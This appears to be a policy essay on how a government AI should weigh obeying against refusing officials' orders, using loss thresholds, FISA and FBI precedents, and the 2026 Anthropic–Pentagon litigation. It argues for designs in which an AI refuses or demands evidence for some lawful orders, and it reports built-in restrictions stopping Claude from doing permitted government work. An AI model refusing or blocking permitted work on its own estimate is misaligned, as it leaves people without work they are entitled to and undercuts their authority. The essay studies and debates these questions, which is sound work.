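Neither obeying nor refusing is a safe default. In order E, the official has ten minutes to stop an attack on hospitals, and patients may die if the system does nothing. An autonomous weapon that wrongly refuses to attack a lawful target is a military version of the same problem. O'Keefe and colleagues discuss it alongside a weapon that kills civilians because its targeting rules are too permissive.

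An agency can do much of the checking before the emergency. Hospitals, network operators and government lawyers could agree on who may order a disconnection, what evidence of an attack is enough, how long a disconnection may last, and which networks nobody may cut off, such as the one that carries emergency calls. During an attack, the system only has to compare the order with the agreement. If this reduces the loss caused by a check from 400 to 10, a check is worthwhile when p is between 1% and 99%, instead of only between 40% and 60%.

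The agreement could also provide a less disruptive substitute, such as blocking traffic from the suspect network to the hospitals while leaving its other connections alone. If that cut the loss from wrongful compliance from 1,000 to 200, the threshold would rise from 50% to 83%. But advance agreements can't cover every attack, and an attacker who knew the criteria could try to make an uninvolved network appear to meet them.

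American surveillance law has a model for emergencies in which officials act first and justify themselves soon afterwards. The government normally needs a judge's order before it conducts electronic surveillance under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA). The U.S. Code's *Issuance of order* lets the Attorney General authorise emergency surveillance without one after reasonably determining that there is no time to get an order and that the facts would justify it. The Attorney General must inform a judge at the time, personally or through someone else, and apply for an order as soon as practicable and within seven days.

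If no judge approves, the surveillance must end when officials have the information they wanted, when the judge denies the application, or after seven days, whichever comes first. The surveillance therefore ends even if the judge never rules. The government also can't use the information as evidence in any proceeding. If the information concerns a "United States person", broadly a citizen or permanent resident, officials can't use it in any other way without that person's consent, unless it indicates a threat of death or serious injury and the Attorney General approves.

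A government AI could handle order E in a similar way. It would cut off the network, notify an official at another agency at the same time, and restore the connection after an hour unless that official confirmed the order. An hour should be long enough to find out who owns the network. The FISA penalty would work less well here. Barring officials from using information discourages them from claiming an emergency needlessly, but nothing can undo an hour in which an innocent clinic had no access to its records.

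Emergency powers also invite false claims. Fine (2010) told Congress in *Statement of Glenn A. Fine, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* how a unit at FBI headquarters had obtained telephone records under a different law, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act. Between March 2003 and November 2006, the unit sent three phone companies at least 722 "exigent letters" covering more than 2,000 numbers. Most of the letters cited urgent circumstances and said subpoenas were on the way. In many cases there was no emergency, and in most cases nobody had asked for a subpoena.

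The letters needed no approval from a supervisor or a lawyer. Some FBI employees told investigators that they thought somebody else had approved the letters, or that they had inherited the practice and couldn't change it. The phone companies' employees were in much the same position as a government AI, since they worked in the FBI's offices and could search the records on request. A senior counterterrorism official said the arrangement was "like having the ATM in your living room". The phone companies' employees could have insisted on the promised subpoenas, but they sometimes drafted the letters themselves for the FBI to sign.

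Later review fixed only part of the damage. FBI lawyers learned of the letters in late 2004 but didn't stop them. Starting in 2006, the bureau issued 11 blanket demands to cover records it already had. The law doesn't allow retroactive demands, so these didn't fix the earlier violations. Some reporters' phone records stayed in an FBI database for more than three years, until Fine's investigators found that the bureau had obtained them improperly. After his office's first report in 2007, the FBI ended the letters, trained its staff and moved the phone companies' employees out. It eventually purged the records for nearly 20% of the numbers listed in the letters and the blanket demands.

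A government AI could log each emergency claim, set a deadline for the supporting papers, and report any that were overdue to a reviewer outside the office. If a unit had several overdue, the system would accept its next emergency order only with the approval of a senior official outside the unit. That official would have to be on call day and night in case the emergency was real.

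## Comparing the designs and deciding who sets the thresholds

Only a scaled design needs deadlines, reviewers and emergency agreements, and an agency might reasonably prefer something simpler. The simplest system carries out whatever the government calls lawful. A slightly stricter one follows the soldier's rule and refuses only manifestly unlawful orders. The agency could also give every order the same threshold, say 10%, or write a list of fixed prohibitions and allow everything else. The remaining two options are scaled. Tiers set an evidence requirement for each of a few classes of order, while a sliding scale raises the requirement continuously with the stakes.

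To compare the six rules, let p be the probability that an order is unlawful, and suppose the five invented orders have the values of p shown below. Suppose also that the fixed prohibitions bar the system from deleting the only copy of a public record or stopping more than 1,000 benefits in a day. The probabilities and the losses used with them are illustrative.

| Rule | A: reschedule inspections (p = 1%) | B: stop one benefit (3%) | C: delete case records (8%) | D: stop 50,000 benefits (5%) | E: cut off a network (30%) |
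|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey whatever the government calls lawful | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out |
| Refuse only manifestly unlawful orders | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out |
| One threshold of 10% | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Carry out | Refuse |
| Fixed prohibitions | Carry out | Carry out | Refuse | Refuse | Carry out |
| Tiers | Carry out | Look at the file first | Ask for the disposal number | Get an outside legal opinion | Act under the advance agreement, then confirm |
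| Sliding scale | Carry out | Check briefly | Check | Check | Carry out |

Obedience and the soldier's rule give the same results because none of the five orders is unlawful on its face. They would differ if the deputy director wrote in his order that he wanted the records gone before the investigators arrived, but people who order evidence destroyed don't usually write down that reason.

With the single threshold, the system gets the two hardest orders wrong. At 10%, it deletes the records under order C and fails to carry out order E, so the attack on the hospitals continues. No other value fixes both, because the threshold must be below 8% to stop order C and above 30% to carry out order E.

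Orders A, C and E have a full set of illustrative losses, so we can add up their expected losses under each rule. The total is about 780 for the single threshold, 380 for obedience or the soldier's rule, 309 for the fixed prohibitions and 301 for tiers or a sliding scale. Order E makes up most of every total, so the ranking depends heavily on it. A tier system that ignored the harm of waiting would also delay order E for a check, raising its total to about 401, which is worse than obeying everything.

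These totals understate the expected loss from always obeying, because a system that never refuses would probably attract more unlawful orders. If that raised p for order C to 20%, the expected loss from carrying it out would be 200 instead of 80.

### Predicting, auditing and gaming the rules

An official can predict how a system will respond under obedience or a fixed prohibition without knowing anything about probability. Tiers are nearly as predictable if the agency publishes which papers each tier requires. On a sliding scale, the official would have to guess both the system's estimate of p and the losses it assigns to her order, and two deletions that look alike to her could get different answers.

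The sliding scale fits the stakes best in theory, but its advantage over tiers is small. Suppose wrongful compliance with an order would cause a loss of 500 and wrongful refusal a loss of 10. The system should then refuse when p, the probability that complying is wrong, exceeds about 2%, but the order's tier sets the threshold at 1%. The two rules give different results only when p is between those figures. At p = 1.5%, refusing has an expected loss of 9.85 and complying 7.5, so using the tier adds 2.35 to the expected loss. If the system can run a check that adds a loss of 1, it would do so under both rules, and the difference disappears. Models' estimates of p are probably too rough for finer thresholds to help anyway.

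Fixed prohibitions are the easiest to audit, because one deleted archive in the log proves that the system broke the rule. For tiers, an auditor can count how many of 200 deletions had a confirmed disposal number. For a sliding scale, she has to reconstruct what the system knew at the time and argue about whether p was 0.8% or 1.2%. Under obedience, she can audit only the officials.

Tiers are the easiest to game at their cutoffs, so they need the running totals described earlier for split orders. A sliding scale has no cutoffs, so reducing an order from 1,001 people to 999 gains almost nothing. But an official can misstate every input, by describing a deletion as partly recoverable or a delay as worse than it is, and each exaggeration makes the system a little more lenient. Officials can get around fixed prohibitions by relabelling the forbidden action. If the system may not delete the only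 copy of a record, somebody may order it to "migrate" the record to a server that is due for scrap.

A few tiers seem best for daily work, with people using the sliding scale's arithmetic only to decide which orders belong in which tier. A short list of fixed prohibitions can take precedence over the tiers. It should stay short because each prohibition also blocks lawful orders of the same kind, such as a deletion that a privacy law requires.

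This design combines parts from the courts, decision theory and the law-following AI proposal. O'Keefe and colleagues already vary their demands with the stakes, but they do so for each deployment rather than each order. Their approach therefore doesn't distinguish orders A and C, which could arrive in the same deployment. Evidence that one part works well by itself is only weak evidence that the combination does.

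### A small unlawful order is still unlawful

A lawyer might object to any scaling. Officials aren't allowed to break the law even in small ways, so a system that accepts a 40% chance that an order is illegal because only some inspections are at stake seems to treat minor laws as optional.

The threshold, however, applies only when the system is unsure whether an order is unlawful. If it knows the order is unlawful (p = 100%), the formula requires refusal for order A just as it does for order D. Low stakes affect how hard the system looks for evidence before it believes the official. Under any rule that lets an office work, the system will carry out some unlawful orders, because p is almost never zero.

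The objection is stronger where the formula sets the threshold above 50%. In the emergency example, a milder substitute for order E had a threshold of 83%, so the system would carry it out even if it was 80% likely to be unlawful. An agency that wants to call its system law-following should probably cap the threshold at 50%, so that the system never carries out an order it estimates is probably unlawful.

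The cap can increase the expected loss. With losses of 200 for wrongly complying and 1,000 for wrongly refusing, and p at 60%, the expected loss is 400 for refusing the substitute and 120 for carrying it out. Some people will find this increase unacceptable while hospitals are under attack. Their best remedy is to persuade the legislature to make the substitute lawful in emergencies, which lowers p.

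Small breaches also add up, as the Robodebt demands did. If 1% of 10,000 routine orders are unlawful and the system carries them all out, it breaks the law 100 times. The lenient tier therefore needs random audits of completed orders, with money set aside to repair any harm the auditors find.

### What developers put in writing

Developers of general-purpose models already mix fixed prohibitions with case-by-case weighing. In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, describes how Anthropic restricts its model, Claude. The company has blocked Claude from helping make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. For much else, it trains Claude on a "constitution", a document of principles such as balancing helpfulness against harm and respecting privacy and political freedom.

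One passage of the constitution that Anthropic published in January 2026 comes close to a scaled threshold. Anthropic wants Claude to decline some tasks even if only one requester in a thousand, or a million, would misuse them, and to perform others even if most requesters have bad intentions, because those tasks could do little harm. The passage is about users in general, not officials' orders. Anthropic also advises that pausing for human confirmation is usually most worthwhile just before a destructive action.

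The constitution also contains a few hard constraints, which no instruction or argument is supposed to override. One forbids Claude from helping anyone seize illegitimate and extreme military, economic or societal control. In less extreme cases, Claude should judge whether power is legitimate by asking whether people gained it fairly, can be held to account by elections or courts, and act openly. Anthropic wrote the document for its general-access models and says that some specialised models don't fully fit it, so an agency can't assume that its own version behaves this way.

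OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, ranks instructions by who gives them. In the late-2025 editions, neither business customers nor users can override the top layer of rules. OpenAI also states that nobody should use its models to facilitate persecution or mass surveillance. When a model works by itself, the Model Spec favours methods that avoid harmful or irreversible side effects.

These principles are sensible, but those editions of the two documents don't specify how much evidence an official must produce before a model carries out a grave order. Either company can also revise its document without asking a legislature.

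### "All lawful uses" against two exceptions

In 2026 a dispute over Anthropic's limits on the Pentagon's use of Claude reached the courts. This account comes mostly from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's usage policy for the Pentagon (which now calls itself the Department of War) prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a human decision. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept those two.

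Anthropic argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, and that Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended. It also argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

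The Pentagon argued that it must be free to use any technology it acquires for any lawful purpose, and that private vendors should not dictate operations, according to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, told Anthropic in a meeting that its concerns were "understandable" but that other vendors would never hold a veto over the military. He later wrote that the president and the American people, "not unelected tech executives", would decide the future of the armed forces.

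The department also had practical worries. The D.C. Circuit notes that built-in restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. In one incident in the California record, a public-health agency was using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic worked with it on a fix. A Pentagon official recalled Anthropic's leaders saying that the department would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of the two limits. In the scaled design, this would make the vendor the second approver, which an officer with ten minutes to act has good reason to dislike.

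"All lawful uses" leaves the department to decide what is lawful, so in practice it is close to plain obedience. The two exceptions are fixed prohibitions that apply even to lawful uses. They restricted the customer more than the software, because the usage policy was purely contractual and Anthropic could neither enforce it technically nor see how the Pentagon used Claude.

A scaled design would have accepted every lawful use and required evidence of lawfulness for the gravest ones. That might have reassured people who feared illegal surveillance, but it would not have addressed Anthropic's stated concerns. A system that follows the law can still be ordered to carry out any surveillance the law fails to prohibit, and a legal opinion won't help a model that can't reliably tell fighters from civilians.

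Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept the clause. He warned that otherwise he would label the company a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. Anthropic refused. That afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it. In early March, Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a risk under two separate statutes.

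Anthropic challenged the designations in two courts. On August 27 Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism and denied it the required process beforehand. She also held that the statute before her, which concerns sabotage by an "adversary", did not cover Anthropic's conduct. The government's own behaviour counted against it, because the day after Hegseth signed the designation, a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei a new draft of the contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

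Lin did not decide which rule was better. Her ruling left the government free to choose its own AI vendor, as National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* points out. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a vendor keeps control over lawful military uses of a mission-critical system.

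The Pentagon won the other case on September 25, by two votes to one. The statute in that case covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to disrupt its use. The majority held that Anthropic did this when it trained restrictions into Claude, whatever its motives. The judges had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower statute, according to the Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). But they found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its opinions.

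Judge Karen Henderson dissented. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* reports her warning that the government could now label any contractor a risk for enforcing restrictions the government dislikes, even lawful ones applied in good faith. The article adds that a software company might be labeled a risk just because it can cut off customers who don't pay.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argued that the ruling puts American firms at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The administration replied on November 18 that the case raises no broadly significant legal questions (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic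 Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks a rehearing is likely because the court has reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are limited evidence for a forecast.

If the September ruling stands, a developer that adopted the scaled design without the agency's agreement, training a model to demand evidence for grave orders, would seem to be manipulating the product, as the majority uses the term. Thresholds that a statute or the contract required would presumably be safer, since the agency would be getting what it ordered.

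### Who should fix the ratios?

The ratio of losses behind a threshold is largely a judgement about values, whereas p is an estimate of facts and law, and different bodies are good at making each.

| Body | Main strength | Main weakness | What it could decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislature | Voters chose it, and it can bind officials | It is slow and can't foresee every order | Which orders are grave, and the least evidence each needs |
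| Agency | It knows what delays and mistakes do | It would be limiting its own orders | Estimates of delay and repair times, which it should publish |
| Developer | It knows how its model fails | Nobody elected it, and it wants the sale | Error rates for p, which outsiders should confirm |
| Court | It has authority over what the law means | It decides only the cases people bring | Whether an order, or a threshold, is lawful |

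An agency with full control could raise its own thresholds by calling every delay a disaster. For order C, if the agency put the loss from wrongful refusal at 500 instead of 10, the threshold would rise from about 1% to 33%.

If developers set the ratios and customers can switch to a more compliant supplier, competition will tend to push the thresholds up. Hegseth feared the opposite problem, a vendor with a veto, but in the same meeting he said that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. A single cautious developer can't stop the thresholds from rising across the industry, but a legislature can set the same minimum for all developers.

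Legislatures require officials to document their decisions, though they seldom state a ratio of losses. Under the statute in the California case, Hegseth had to consult procurement officials before excluding a supplier. He also had to find in writing that the exclusion was necessary and that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and to notify Congress. Pentagon regulations added a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. A government AI that had received the exclusion order could have looked for a record of each step. The government later conceded procedural errors, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found nothing in the record about which less intrusive measures the department had considered.

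Judges can compare losses too, but they may defer more, rather than less, when the stakes are high. In April the high stakes made the appeals court more deferential, and it refused to suspend the Pentagon's exclusion while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the court contrasted a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company with judicial management of military technology during a war.

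This makes sense under the threshold formula if a war raises the loss from wrongly blocking the military more than the loss from wrongly excluding a supplier. A legislature should therefore specify which mistake it considers worse for each class of order, instead of just requiring more evidence when the stakes are high.

### A machine that demands reasons from an elected government

Hegseth's complaint about unelected executives also applies to software. Voters can choose and remove a president or parliament, but they didn't elect the model, and its developer may have trained it under an earlier government with different priorities. If the model asks the new government to justify a lawful policy, it delays what people voted for. Civil servants can be obstructive too, but a president can argue with them, and they don't all refuse at once.

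Executive Order 14215, which Trump signed in February 2025, strengthens the objection in American law. The order makes the president's and the attorney general's legal opinions binding on executive-branch employees in their official duties. Employees may not present a contrary interpretation as the position of the United States without authorisation. If a government AI must follow the same rule, it can't question the legality of an order that the attorney general has declared lawful.

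The presumption of regularity covers the facts behind an order, and the executive order covers the law. A system that fully applied both would have nothing left to examine and would obey any order the government called lawful.

O'Keefe and colleagues treat the executive branch's authority over legal interpretation as an open question for law-following AI. They also argue that aligning AI with the law is more legitimate than aligning it with a set of values. This is a good reply to the complaint about unelected executives, because the demand for a disposal number comes from a records law that elected legislators passed, not from the developer's opinions about archives. An executive order can't amend that law or overrule a court.

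It doesn't settle cases in which the statute is unclear and the president has a plausible reading. Supporters of strong presidential control would say that somebody has to choose between plausible readings, and an elected president has a better claim than a language model. They seem right about routine and middling orders, for which the system could accept the attorney general's reading unless a court had rejected it. For orders in the strictest tier, the system could treat that reading as one piece of evidence and ask for confirmation from outside the executive, if a statute authorised it to. Without such a statute, the agency would be using software to give itself a power that its staff don't have.

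A second reply is that asking for evidence differs from vetoing an order. The official can supply the evidence, appeal to a reviewer or give the job to a human clerk. But if the agency has replaced everyone who could stop 50,000 benefits by hand, the system's refusal becomes a veto in practice. The agency should therefore keep enough trained staff to carry out a lawful order that the system has wrongly refused. Those staff could also carry out an unlawful order, but they would be personally accountable for doing so.

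The presence of human staff wouldn't guarantee much resistance. The president posted his order against Anthropic at 3:47 on a Friday afternoon. The same day, the personnel office blocked Claude and the government's purchasing agency announced that it was suspending access. The instruction to cancel everything was "[p]er POTUS", according to an internal State Department message. National Law Review reports that Judge Lin later found that several agencies had no legal authority of their own to cut off Anthropic and did so only because the president told them to. The officials may have believed that the order was lawful, and switching software off is easier to reverse than most of the grave orders discussed here. Still, anyone who argues for making a government AI ask questions shouldn't assume that human staff always do.

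### One judge and every system

If the system accepts courts as the authority on law, a ruling by one judge could change the behaviour of every copy at once. O'Keefe and colleagues raise this problem and suggest using a panel instead of a single judge. If each of three panel members has a 10% chance of misreading a statute, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will misread it only 2.8% of the time. Three judges with the same outlook would misread it more often, and three copies of one AI model would be barely more reliable than one.

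A panel's decision can also depend on one person. The appeals court upheld Anthropic's exclusion by a single vote, and a different third judge might have reversed the result. A larger panel makes this less likely but takes longer to decide.

A better protection may be to limit how far each ruling applies. The system would immediately obey an injunction in every agency the injunction covers, even if a single judge issued it. It would change its general reading of a statute only after a panel or a higher court had ruled. In the meantime, copies in other agencies would raise their estimate of p for similar orders and so send more of the grave ones for a check.

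Both Anthropic rulings could then apply at the same time. Systems that manage Pentagon purchasing would follow the September ruling and leave Claude out of the department's contracts. The Associated Press notes that this ruling doesn't bar Anthropic's products from the federal government as a whole, so a system at another agency would have no reason to exclude them from its own purchases. If an official there ordered it to exclude them, citing only the Pentagon case, the system should ask which law applied to that agency.
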